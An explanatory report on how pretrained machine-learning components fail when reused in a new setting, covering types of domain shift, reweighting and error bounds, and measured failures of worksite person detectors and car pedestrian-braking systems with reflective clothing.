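# Reusing Pretrained AI Components in a New Setting: How Changed Conditions Cause Failures

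## Reuse of trained components and the ways a setting can change

A pretrained component is a piece of machine learning built for one use that other people can apply to another. It may be a single model, a module inside a larger program or a complete product. The source setting is the use its makers trained and tested it for, and the target setting is the new use. Such reuse is routine and often works.

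When a reused component fails, it tends to run as before and report no fault but give wrong answers more often, because the target setting differs from the source setting in some respect that nobody checked. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) gives the example of a system that finds people in social-media photos but may not recognise workers in protective equipment. Some changes of setting leave the old data and test results usable after a correction, but it often takes new data from the target setting to tell whether a given change is one of these.

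### What developers reuse, and why

Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Software Dependencies 2.0*, examined 401 open-source projects whose core functions relied on pretrained models. The simplest form of reuse they describe is to use a model unchanged. For example, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photos, sorts a new but similar set of pictures. More often, developers change the model. Some remove its last layer and keep the rest as a frozen module that turns each input into a list of numbers, which other software then searches, ranks or groups. Others attach a new output layer for their own categories, or fine-tune the model by continuing its training on data from the new use, sometimes while holding the lower layers fixed.

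Extracting such lists of numbers was the main purpose in 59% of the reuse pipelines in the sample. In half of the projects, the pretrained model also interacted with other models, for instance by passing its output to a second one. Failures can spread through these connections. If a frozen module maps a helmeted head and a traffic cone to nearly the same numbers, a later model that relies on those numbers has little chance of telling them apart, however well its developers trained it.

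A buyer who installs a finished AI product may have access to neither its parameters nor its training data, a case that open-source code does not show. Steimers and Schneider count such complete systems among the things people reuse, alongside components, modules and trained models. Because these buyers can adjust little, they depend most heavily on the new setting being similar to the original one. Fine-tuning allows more correction, but only for situations that the new data contain. Starting from a broadly pretrained model also has limits, since, as a rule of thumb, pretraining helps with poor extrapolation but not with biases in the data (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry, 2025, *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training Is Right for You*).

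Developers accept this dependence mostly because of cost. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the cost of training the most expensive models grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. Few teams that need an image classifier face costs like that, but nearly all of them face a smaller version of the problem because labelled examples from their own setting are scarce. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a spam filter. An email provider has many labelled messages from its current users but none from a new customer. It cannot train a filter for that customer from scratch, so it adapts the existing one.

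The supply of trained models has grown to match. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main public platform for sharing them, reports more than 2 million public models and says that its users increasingly create derivatives of existing models as well as download them. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced which models were derived from which across 1.86 million models. One language model from IBM, Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Someone who reuses a model from the last generation inherits the choices of everyone who developed the models it descends from, most of whom had some other use in mind.

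### A specification that nobody wrote down

In conventional software, developers write code to satisfy a specification, and a later user can consult that document to check whether a new use falls within it. A learned component doesn't allow this check because, as Steimers and Schneider explain, the training data have to describe the specification implicitly. For example, a model trained to recognize people from photos taken at parties and on beaches learns whatever the people in those photos have in common. It can end up working only for people whose hair and shoulders are visible, because of the photos used and without anyone having chosen that limit.

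*Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, a 2025 paper on requirements engineering, also says that developers often leave their assumptions about the operating context implicit, for example when they select a training dataset. It adds that this is risky because a model learns statistical correlations that hold in the training context but may not reflect cause and effect, so its performance can deviate drastically when the context changes.

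In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) followed one project for 15 months, a classifier that sorts citizens' proposals by theme for Brazil's national participation platform. They reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from 43 project documents and interviewed six participants about how these had come about. The team had formalised only 40% of the 95. Even the central requirement, the list of categories, was set informally. The team brought in a government vocabulary for comparison, then began to judge results by it. No requirements document recorded the change, but it appeared in scripts, slides and meeting notes. This is a single case, and the paper's first author worked on the project, so 40% is not an estimate for the industry. The case does show that a component can be ready for reuse while most of what a second user would need to know is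 still known only to the first team.

The documentation that comes with models is often missing or short. Laufer and colleagues found model cards, which are developers' descriptions of a model's uses, performance and risks, for 67% of the models on Hugging Face. The median length was about 238 words, and a derived model's card tends to be shorter than its parent's. Training data have also become harder to inspect. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with disclosed training data received 79.3% of downloads from the platform in 2022 and 39% in 2025. If the training data are the closest thing to a specification, users without access to them cannot check whether they covered a given situation.

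### State space and the three classic shifts

The state space of a use is the range of situations that the system can meet there. Steimers and Schneider illustrate its size with a robot arm that works beside people. An engineer could require that the arm never reach for a human, but "human" covers an enormous range of shapes, postures and clothes. Requiring instead that the arm grip only certain workpieces, which the engineer can specify completely, serves the same purpose with a far smaller state space. Most learned components can't be restricted this way, because people choose machine learning for tasks and surroundings that they cannot fully describe. Two uses can therefore share a task description, such as "find the people in the picture", but have very different state spaces.

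Domain shift is the general name for any difference between the data of the source setting and the data of the target setting. To sort the possibilities, write x for an input, y for the right answer, and P(x, y) for how often each pair occurs. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting this into factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(x) is the frequency of each input, P(y | x) is the probability of each answer given the input, P(y) is the frequency of each answer, and P(x | y) is the probability of each input given the answer. Each classic shift is a change in one of these factors.

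- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. A vision model trained on daytime images goes into use at night, an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025).
- Label shift: P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. A disease is ten times rarer in the new clinic, but patients who have it show the same symptoms.
- Concept shift: P(y | x) changes. A machine runs faster than before, so a distance between operator and machine that used to be safe is now too short, although the sensor gives the same reading. (Steimers and Schneider use this case, under the name of concept drift.)

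Label shift changes how common each answer is, which also changes the probability of an answer given the input. Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. In a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, a patient with the symptom has a 67% chance of having it. In a clinic where 2% of patients have the disease, that chance is 14%. A component that learned the first figure will raise far too many alarms in the second clinic, even though the disease and the symptom are unchanged. Because the probability changed only as a result of the disease's frequency, a developer who knows the new frequency can correct for it.

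Real settings rarely change in only one factor at a time. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points out that P(x) and P(y | x) can change together, and that methods designed for covariate shift alone or concept shift alone then fall short. For example, a hospital with older patients may well also follow a different treatment protocol. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a broader assumption that covers both covariate and label shift, and states that meaningful prediction of the target labels is not feasible without any assumption about the nature of the shift.

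Classifying a change is partly a choice, because unlabelled data from the target setting can show that some inputs have become more or less common, but not whether the right answers have changed too. A developer who treats the change as covariate shift is claiming that the right answer for each input has stayed the same, and needs labelled examples or good background knowledge to support that claim.

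### Missing support

All three definitions rest on an unstated assumption that the source data include relevant examples for every situation in the target setting, which is often false. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs to which it gives nonzero probability. Support is missing when the target setting contains situations with no examples in the source data.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show why inputs that never occur in the source setting differ in kind from an extreme covariate shift, in which they would only be very rare there. The source distribution determines P(y | x) only for inputs that occur in it, and any value is consistent with it elsewhere. There is therefore no answer to whether the correct output for an input outside that region is the same as it was in the source setting, and an average that includes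 such inputs can take arbitrary values. Concept shift, by the usual definition, becomes undefined, and no amount of source data can estimate it.

The component still produces an output. Steimers and Schneider note that many classifiers offer a rough measure of confidence, which is how far an input lies from the boundary between two categories. A large distance is a sign of reliability where training data are dense. Where there are few or no data, the learning method places the boundary arbitrarily, so the distance is meaningless. A high confidence score is therefore not evidence that the training data included similar situations.

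Whether the source data support a new input depends on the level of description. Almost every new photo differs pixel by pixel from those in the source data, and most models handle this well. The important question is whether the source data lack whole kinds of situation, and someone has to decide which kinds to count. Helmets are easy to think of, but the kinds that cause trouble may be ones that no one thought to list.

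### Reweighting, with numbers

When support exists but is thin, the standard correction is to reweight the data. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled photos from the source setting, of which 1% show a person in a helmet, and the share in the target setting will be 60%. The average error over the 10,000 photos is a very poor guide to the error in the target setting, because so few of them show helmets. The developer can weight each photo by the frequency of its type in the target setting divided by the frequency of that type in the source setting. Helmet photos get a weight of 0.60 ÷ 0.01 = 60, and the others get 0.40 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.40. The weighted average of the errors then estimates the error in the target setting, and training with the same weights pushes the model towards the situations it will meet there.

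The price is precision. After reweighting, the 100 helmet photos carry 60% of the total weight, and a single mistake on one of them moves the estimated error by 0.6 percentage points. The effective sample size expresses this loss as the number of photos, drawn directly from the target setting, that would be equally informative. Square each group's share in the target setting, divide by its share in the source setting, add the results, and divide the number of photos by the sum:

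10,000 ÷ (0.60² ÷ 0.01 + 0.40² ÷ 0.99) = 10,000 ÷ 36.16 ≈ 277

Ben-David and colleagues prove a guarantee for weighted errors that uses this quotient in place of the sample size. Under it, an error rate measured on 10,000 equally weighted photos is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 95% probability. With an effective sample size of 277, the margin is about 8.2 points.

Matters get worse quickly as helmets become rarer in the source data:

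| Helmet photos among 10,000 | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 277 |
| 10 | 600 | 28 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 2.8 |
| 0 | undefined | none |

In the last row, the weight would be 0.60 divided by zero, and there is no helmet photo to apply it to. No other choice of weights helps, because the remaining 10,000 photos contain no information about how the component handles helmets. The solution is to collect helmet photos.

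This kind of correction therefore needs source data that contain every kind of situation found in the target setting. It also needs the labelling rule to be the same in both settings, a condition that Mohri's lecture slides, *Advanced Machine Learning*, include in the definition of the problem. In the example, the helmets in the source photos must also resemble those in the target setting. If the 100 photos show cyclists in the park and the new use is in a foundry, the weights correct the overall frequency of helmets, but the source photos still include no examples of foundry helmets with visors down.

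### A bound on the error in the target setting

Reweighting needs the developer to know which feature of the inputs has changed. Ben-David and colleagues asked a more general question, about when a classifier trained on source data will do well on target data at all. Leaving out a term that accounts for finite samples, their answer for a classifier with two possible outputs is

target error ≤ source error + ½ d(HΔH) + λ

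The source error is the share of wrong answers in the source setting, which is the figure a developer usually has to hand.

The middle term measures how far apart the inputs of the two settings are. H is the set of all classifiers that the learning method could have produced. Any two of them disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs, is half the HΔH-divergence. Differences between the settings that no classifier in H can pick up do not affect it. Estimating the divergence requires only unlabelled inputs from both settings. In practice the group approximated a closely related divergence by training another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The settings are close by this measure if that classifier does no better than guessing, and as far apart as they can be if it separates the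 inputs perfectly.

The third term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. It is small when one classifier can serve both settings, but must be large when the right answers conflict. For example, suppose each input is equally frequent in both settings, but the right answer differs for a tenth of them. Every classifier is then wrong about each of those inputs in at least one setting, so λ is at least 0.10.

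Suppose a component is wrong on every helmet photo and right on everything else, while another classifier in H gets every photo right, so λ is zero. Helmet photos make up 1% of source photos and 60% of target photos, so the component's source error is only 1%. The two classifiers disagree on exactly the helmet photos, so half the divergence is 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59. The bound is therefore 0.01 + 0.59 + 0 = 0.60, which equals the component's actual error in the target setting.

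If the helmet photos are removed from the source data, half the divergence becomes 0.60 and the same component's source error becomes zero. The bound still holds and is still 60%. But it would also be 60% for a component that handles helmets flawlessly, because that component has zero source error too. Under missing support, the bound can indicate a possible problem but can't show whether there is one.

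Another obstacle is that λ includes an error rate in the target setting. Estimating it takes labelled target data, and the group concede that anyone with enough to do so accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. They assumed λ was negligible in their own experiment, which trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon product reviews and tested them on reviews of clothing. Praise for a book and praise for a coat plausibly use many of the same words. More distant kinds of product produced higher error, as predicted. But the bound was useless as a numerical guarantee, because for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss.

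Later work has tried to replace λ with a term that measures concept shift directly, and Chen and Xia found the undefined averages in that work. They propose matching source inputs with nearby target inputs and comparing the right answers within each pair, which gives a quantity that stays well defined even when the supports do not overlap. This makes it easier to diagnose a shift after the fact, but its error bound assumes that the classifier's output changes only gradually as the input changes. The method also requires labelled examples from both settings, so a developer with no labels from the target setting is not much better off than in 2009.

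### When the requirement changes

A component can also fail in a new setting even if its error rate stays the same, because the new use tolerates fewer errors. A speech recogniser that gets 98 words in 100 right is good enough for searchable meeting notes. If the same people use the same microphones to dictate 50-word prescriptions, then at the same accuracy there will be an average of one wrong word per prescription, and some of those errors will be in the dose. Measures of domain shift may not detect this problem, since the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs, P(x, y), could in principle be identical in both settings while the consequences of an error differ.

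In Steimers and Schneider's example, the workplace use has a different state space and also demands higher precision, which they name as a separate cause of trouble. A new setting can also change which type of error matters more. A photo service may prefer to miss a face occasionally rather than tag a stranger, while a protective device must miss almost nobody, even if that means some false alarms.

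To notice such a change, a developer has to know what level of performance the first users considered good enough, and for which errors. This information is also often unrecorded. In the Brazilian project, Ferreira and colleagues found that people accepted the classifier based on a mixture of technical metrics, expert judgement and political assessment, with no shared threshold and no evaluation of its usefulness in practice. A second agency that took over the classifier could measure its accuracy on its own proposals, but would have no agreed figure from the first use for comparison.

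## A people recogniser for social-media photos used in a workplace

Steimers and Schneider, who work at the safety institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, list what can go wrong when AI becomes part of protective devices and assistance systems. One brief example is a system that recognises people in social-media photos. They say it can't easily identify people for an assistance system at work, because it had no training data on workers in protective equipment and because the workplace requires higher precision. They conclude that even moving a system to another environment, such as another industry, is not easy.

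Steimers and Schneider's example is hypothetical. They did not test a photo recogniser in a factory, and they give no failure rates. How much accuracy such a system would lose depends on its training photos. One trained on many photos of skiers and motorcyclists might recognise people in helmets quite well.

Their word "identify" can mean naming a person, which usually depends on the face, or detecting that a person is present, which depends more on the outline of the body. A machine that has to stop before it hits someone only needs to detect people. By "precision" they seem to mean accuracy in general, but in machine learning the word usually means the share of detections that are correct.

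### The portability trap

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe a similar mistake, which they call the portability trap. Designers fail to understand that a tool built for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. They trace this to how programmers are trained, which is to regard code that works anywhere as better code. Machine learning encourages this attitude by sorting problems by type of task, so the same classification method appears to suit predicting who will reoffend, default on a loan or be a bad employee. Describing the task as "detect people" likewise makes the photo recogniser look suitable for a factory.

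According to both papers, a tool can fail even when it is reused in the same field. Steimers and Schneider mention moving a tool between industries, and Selbst and colleagues mention moving one between court jurisdictions, whose fairness concerns may differ too much for one system to serve both.

They disagree about how much data can help. If a recogniser fails because its training photos lacked protective equipment, adding photos that show it is an obvious remedy. Selbst and colleagues object that technical methods for adapting a model treat context only as a shift in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which leaves out much of what changes. In one of their cases, a judge follows a computer's risk scores only some of the time, so a fairness guarantee calculated for the scores alone may not hold for the judge's decisions.

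*Toolbox Spotter* (Eiffert, Wendel and colleagues, 2021) describes a camera system for worksites that warns operators of heavy machinery about people nearby. In pilot studies, users found visible and audible warnings either too distracting or too easy to overlook, and some misused the system or stopped using it. The developers chose a vibrating band instead. No collection of worksite photos would have revealed these problems, though photos can help test whether the system detects a person in a helmet.

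### What missing clothing does to recall

To see how missing data could affect the result, take some invented numbers. The recogniser finds 98% of people in ordinary clothing and 50% of people in full protective equipment. At the new workplace, 60% of workers wear full equipment. Overall recall is then

0.40 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.392 + 0.300 = 0.692

or about 69%. If only 1% of the people in the original photos wore such equipment, the developers would have measured

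0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.50 ≈ 0.975

On social-media photos, the weakness made a difference of half a percentage point, so nobody would have had much reason to investigate it. In the workplace, the same model misses 31% of people instead of 2.5%.

Improving recall for people in ordinary clothing would barely help. Even if the recogniser found all of them, overall recall would only rise to 70%. To reach 95%, recall for people in full equipment would have to rise from 50% to about 93%. The average also doesn't show that almost all the missed people are in full equipment, and they probably have the more dangerous jobs.

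### What a stricter requirement does

Now suppose that the developers have fixed the clothing problem and the system misses 1% of approaches, whatever people wear. For a photo service this would be an excellent result, since users can tag the occasional missed friend by hand. But if people approach a machine ten times an hour (again an invented figure), there will be

10 × 0.01 = 0.1 misses per hour

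which is nearly one in each eight-hour shift. For many protective functions, safety engineers ask for something on the order of one dangerous failure per million hours. The recogniser is worse than that by a factor of 100,000, and would need to miss no more than one approach in ten million.

The comparison gives only a sense of scale. The target is defined for hardware faults, such as a sticking relay, not a trained model's mistakes. A missed approach is also not necessarily an accident, because the person may stop in time. But the gap is so large that these differences may not account for it. If only one missed approach in a thousand were dangerous, the system would still be 100 times worse than the target.

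A miss rate that low would also be very hard to demonstrate. By a common rule of thumb, if a test of n cases has no misses, we can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3/n. Showing a rate below one in ten million would therefore take 30 million approaches without a miss. At one machine with ten approaches an hour, that would take about 340 years of observation.

Developers can make the system detect more people by lowering the confidence required to raise an alarm, but this causes more false alarms. At its default setting, Eiffert and colleagues' system had an average recall of 82% and a precision of 84%, counted frame by frame. A more sensitive setting raised recall to 91% and lowered precision to 75%.

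### Why more frames may not help

A camera takes many frames each second, so a recogniser that misses a person in one frame may detect them in the next. If the misses are independent and each frame has a 50% chance of a miss, the chance of missing someone in ten frames in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

But suppose the recogniser finds every worker in one kind of overalls and none in another, and half of the workforce wears each kind. Recall per frame is 50% here too, yet half of the workers stay undetected however many frames the camera records. Let p be the chance that the system misses a particular worker in any one frame. If each worker's misses are independent from frame to frame, the share of workers missed in all n frames is the average of pⁿ over the workforce. As n grows, this share falls towards the share of workers for whom p is 1.

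Misses caused by clothing tend to persist, because a worker's jacket and visor look much the same from one frame to the next. Motion blur and passing obstructions are temporary. The Toolbox Spotter results show how well a system can perform when its misses are brief. Eiffert and colleagues tested the system on 34 clips of about 20 seconds each. Although its default setting missed people in many individual frames, it raised an alert for every person at some point, and more than half of the alerts came within 0.6 seconds. The developers had fine-tuned their models on 15,870 labelled images of construction scenes, which probably included similar clothing. Performance was significantly lower on a separate set of clips in which people were, for example, very far away or heavily hidden throughout.

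A buyer can't tell from per-frame recall alone how many people the system will miss altogether. The buyer also needs to know whether the misses are spread across all workers or concentrated on the same few.

### Filling the gap in the data

Karlsson, Strand and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Detection of Personal Protective Equipment and Safety Gear on Industry Workers*, built a detector for an entry gate that checks whether people are wearing the right equipment. It detects gear rather than people, but the tests illustrate what targeted data can do. The first version, trained on public photos, found nearly all hard hats and safety vests, but at 5 metres it found only 9% of hearing protectors and 4% of safety glasses.

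The group first added copies of existing photos with altered brightness, contrast and sharpness. At 5 metres, recall for hearing protection stayed at 9%. They then moved the test to a plain background with the camera at head height, and cropped each image to the person, which brought it to 16%. Finally they took 221 new photos of two people wearing glasses and hearing protection, in surroundings like those of the test, and trained on these and altered copies of them. The test showed two other people. Recall changed as follows:

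| Item and distance | Before the new photos | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing protection, 3 m | 76% | 100% |
| Hearing protection, 5 m | 16% | 54% |
| Safety glasses, 3 m | 62% | 96% |
| Safety glasses, 5 m | 60% | 58% |

Adding a couple of hundred suitable photos improved recognition far more than the altered copies alone had. It didn't improve recognition of glasses at 5 metres, which Karlsson and colleagues attribute to the glasses being small and transparent. More data can't restore detail that the camera doesn't capture. The test included only two people, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

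Worksite photos may also have poor labels. Choi and Greer (2024), in *Evaluating Cascaded Methods of Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Detection*, examined a public dataset of 7,063 images of workers in hard hats. Many of the images plainly show people but have no "person" label. In a test, correctly detecting one of these people counts as a false alarm. The effect on training is arguably worse, because the usual methods treat anything unlabelled as background, so the detector learns from these images that a worker in a hard hat is not a person.

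Datasets also differ in how they name things. A second dataset that Choi and Greer used has separate labels for "person with helmet" and "person without helmet". A general detector that outputs "person" matches neither label until someone merges them. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out that, when comparing datasets in general, a lower score may reflect a real difference in appearance or only a difference in vocabulary.

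A company that collects its own footage can still lose the examples it most needs. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, studied this problem at Gritt Robotics, whose robots move among crews building solar farms. The company's software finds people in the footage, estimates their joint positions, and discards examples where the estimate is too uncertain. Kneeling, squatting and deeply bent workers made up only about 2% of the examples it kept. In four separate checks, these workers appeared to pass the filter between 0.26 and 0.66 times as often as others. The checks may mislabel poses, and they exclude people the software never found. Still, the filter probably makes kneeling workers look even rarer than they are. Agarwal and colleagues recommend keeping an example for training a person detector if the box around the person is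 right, even if the joint positions are uncertain.

Developers also have to keep adding data. Eiffert and colleagues add images from each new site to both their training set and their test set. This keeps the system up to date, but they split their general dataset at random into training and test images. If images from one site end up in both sets, the test is a poor measure of how well the system would work when first used at a new site.

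New sites are likely to differ. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Model for Interpretable and Fine-Grained Detection of Safety Compliance*, list hard hats, high-visibility vests and heavy-duty gloves for construction, but hairnets, face shields, aprons and latex gloves for chemical plants. They warn that a model for recognising equipment in one industry may fail in another. *DICL-Qwen3VL* (2026) adds that workwear varies in colour, texture and style across companies, project stages and job roles. Neither passage includes a test of a model from one industry in another, so they add more reasoning than evidence to support Steimers and Schneider's conclusion. *TrajGATFormer* (2025) reports a recall of 99.4% for its detector in a study of off-site construction, but acknowledges that the model has difficulty in drastically different environments.

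Weather and light can greatly reduce a detector's performance even when the industry stays the same. Ding and Luo (2023), in *Personal Protective Equipment Detection in Extreme Construction Conditions*, trained a detector on ordinary images of workers and then tested it on 101 real photos with fog, rain, dust, glare or poor light. Average precision, which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.84 to 0.59 for workers. Training with simulated bad conditions raised it to 0.76. For safety vests, it fell from 0.81 to 0.39, and the simulation recovered only 0.04 of that loss. Simulated data can evidently help where real photos are scarce, but the benefit varies a lot between objects.

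### Tests of general-purpose detectors in 2025 and 2026

Engineers reuse general person detectors in workplaces. *Privacy-Preserving Computer Vision for Industry* (2025), for instance, used a pretrained detector to find people in 1,800 frames from a warehouse with automated trucks. Newer "open-vocabulary" detectors look for whatever a user describes in words, rather than for a fixed list of objects. They learned from far more images than older detectors did, so one might expect them to have filled the gap that Steimers and Schneider described in 2022.

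Choi and Greer's test suggests that open-vocabulary detectors had only partly filled this gap by 2024. They ran one such detector, OWLv2, on 5,210 worksite images without further training. Its average precision was 0.68 for people and 0.65 for hard hats. It missed the helmet of a hunched, partly hidden worker and, in one image, labelled construction machinery as a person. Some of the apparent errors were due to missing labels that remained after Choi and Greer cleaned the data. When the model first located each person and then searched only that part of the image for a hard hat, the hard-hat score fell to 0.47. With this method, a hard hat cannot be detected if the model has already missed its wearer.

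Agarwal and colleagues ran a more controlled test on simulated construction scenes. They fine-tuned a detector pretrained on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photos, on 200 worksite images. It found 87.5% of people in 50 other images from the same dataset, but 54.6% of standing workers in the simulated scenes. When the same figures knelt or bent in the same places, the rate fell by about 17 percentage points. Because a kneeling person is smaller in the image, the team also resized the figures to equal height in a subset of scenes with little crowding. This reduced the gap in that subset from about 29 points to between 18 and 25. OWLv2's detection rate also fell for these poses, by about 15 points across all scenes, but its results on the small subset were too uncertain to confirm this.

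In a side result, recall rose by about 17 points when the team replaced the simulated people with a different set of standing figures. Changing how the people looked had as large an effect as changing their posture. The people were computer-rendered, and the experiment was not designed to separate clothing from other features, so the numbers may not carry over to real sites.

Similarity between the old and new settings can also be a poor guide to which pretrained model will adapt best. Manohar and Roidl (2026), in *Benchmarking Recurrent Event-Based Object Detection for Industrial Multi-Class Recognition on MTevent*, tested two pretrained models on people in warehouse and factory-like scenes. The scenes were recorded with event cameras, which capture changes in brightness instead of full images. Without further training, a model pretrained on driving scenes scored an average precision of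 0.000, and one pretrained to detect people for robots scored 0.136. Workers carrying objects may be part of the problem, because the worker and the load can merge into one shape.

Manohar and Roidl then fine-tuned both models to recognise people and 16 kinds of object. The driving model now scored higher, averaging 0.329 against 0.258 for the other model, while a model with no pretraining averaged 0.285. A developer who had chosen between the two pretrained models by testing them before fine-tuning would have picked the one that ended up worse than no pretraining. The scores cover all 17 categories, and each comes from a single training run.

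Fine-tuning a model on too little data can make it worse at tasks it could already do. *Privacy-Aware Synthetic Video Benchmarking and Relational Evaluation for Worker-Under-Suspended-Load Detection* (2026) used an open-vocabulary detector because labelled videos of people under crane loads are scarce. Early attempts to fine-tune it with few labels gave unstable results and made it worse at detecting people, so the project used the detector without fine-tuning it.

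With an open-vocabulary detector, the wording of the request is another condition that can change. *Pro-Bench* (Nwankwo, Alaran and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 versions of such models on images from robots in mines, industrial sites and other places. Ten did best with short labels, and only one did best with freely worded descriptions. Models with similar overall scores also differed in how consistently they found the same object when the wording changed. The benchmark covers many kinds of object and gives no separate result for workers, but it suggests that someone who replaces "person" with a careful description of a worker in full equipment should check whether the change helped.

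General models that answer questions about images have produced many false alarms on a related task, checking construction photos for violations of a basic rule on protective equipment. *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites results from a 2024 dataset paper in which a GPT model found 76.4% of violations, but about four in five of its reports were wrong (20.4% precision). With five worked examples in the prompt, it found 89.4%, and precision fell slightly to 18.2%. Current models may do much better. In the 2025 study, smaller models did better when the researchers gave them clear prompts for one rule at a time and took a majority vote over several answers.

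None of these tests compares the same real people with and without protective equipment, which would directly test Steimers and Schneider's example. Crash-avoidance tests with road workers' clothing and face recognition tests with masks come closer to that comparison.

### Asking less of the component

Steimers and Schneider suggest restating the task so that the system no longer has to recognise people, as with the robot arm that may grip only listed workpieces.

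The restatement also changes how the system responds to anything unfamiliar. A system that looks for humans will treat a worker in a new kind of suit as safe to grip if it fails to recognise them, whereas one that looks for listed workpieces will keep the arm still if it recognises none. A classifier can still mistake a grey glove for a grey part, but there are far fewer ways to make that mistake, and engineers can test many of them.

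However, the new requirement covers only gripping, and an arm that never picks up a person can still hit one on its way to a workpiece. Steimers and Schneider advise designers to consider whether a safety function needs machine learning at all, and there are older methods for preventing collisions. A light curtain stops a machine when anything interrupts its beams, so it works whatever a person is wearing. It also stops the machine for a passing trolley. Such unnecessary stops reduce production time, which is one reason people want cameras that can distinguish a person from a trolley.

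*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a camera unit that watches the area around a robot and estimates people's positions using a public model, without retraining. The unit learns where operators work and which stops passers-by cause, then proposes new boundaries for the protective zones. A safety engineer reviews the proposal and puts it into operation in the usual way. The camera unit neither controls the robot nor forms part of the safety circuit, so missing a worker in one frame does not leave the arm running. However, if the model regularly misses workers in a certain kind of clothing, the unit's map will show too few people where those workers walk, and the engineer will need another source of information to notice the error.

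## Road workers' clothing and face masks: two measured failures

Two sets of tests in the United States measured how protective gear affects systems that recognise people. In one, researchers drove cars with automatic brakes towards a dummy and changed its clothes between runs. In the other, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran face recognition software on the same photos with and without a digitally added mask. Both sets of tests changed only people's appearance, so they isolate one cause of failure.

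The right answer stayed the same too. A car should brake for a pedestrian in any jacket, and a traveller in a mask is still the person in the passport. Both cases are therefore covariate shift, or missing support if the training data contained no such clothes or masks. Neither is reuse in the strict sense, because each component was still doing its original job, but on people who looked different from those in the standard tests.

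### Three cars and four outfits

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors, often cameras and radar, to detect a pedestrian in the car's path, and brakes if the driver does not react in time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested it at night on a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester, as reported in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). Each car drove at 25 mph toward an adult-sized dummy crossing the road.

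The dummy wore all black, all white, a reflective jacket with black trousers, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, in a pattern similar to that on road workers' outfits. The researchers ran the tests with no road lighting, with 10 lux of light on the crossing, and with 20 lux, the level the federal government recommends.

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%. The Subaru avoided it in all but one. With low beams, the Honda and the Mazda reduced their speed before reaching the dummy by these averages:

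| Car and road lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

Neither car slowed at all for the reflective strips under any lighting. The Honda failed completely when the dummy wore the reflective jacket. The jacket helped the Mazda, except under the brightest lighting, where the Mazda did better with black clothes. Doubling the light from 10 to 20 lux made the Honda worse at stopping for a dummy in white. Conditions that make a pedestrian easier for a driver to see evidently don't reliably help these systems. Reflective clothing also varies too much to be tested with a single garment.

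The Subaru's only collision also involved the strips, at 10 lux, a condition in which it slowed by 82% on average. David Kidd, who led the study, said in Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People in Reflective* (2025) that the Subaru's performance shows "it can be done".

IIHS says it is not clear why the other two cars struggled. Kidd thinks the moving strips help drivers, who quickly recognise the pattern as a walking person, but probably confounded the cars' sensors. The training data may have contained few people dressed this way, the strips may have dazzled the camera, or the software may have detected something but not classed it as a reason to brake. A test that measures only whether the car slows down can't separate these explanations. Nor can the comparison with the Subaru, since the cars may differ in sensors, training data and braking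 rules.

### What the usual rating had covered

In the standard IIHS test, the pedestrian dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Under the night-time ratings that IIHS used before 2024, the Forester was rated "superior", the top grade, and the CR-V "advanced". IIHS had not rated the CX-5 at night. Buyers could not have learned from the CR-V's good grade that reflective strips could stop the system from responding.

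The grade did not mean the CR-V would reliably slow for pedestrians in dark clothes either. On an unlit road with low beams, it did not slow for the all-black dummy, and with high beams it slowed by only 40% on average. The clothing problem added to a known weakness at night. Earlier IIHS research had found that automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes a negligible difference on dark roads.

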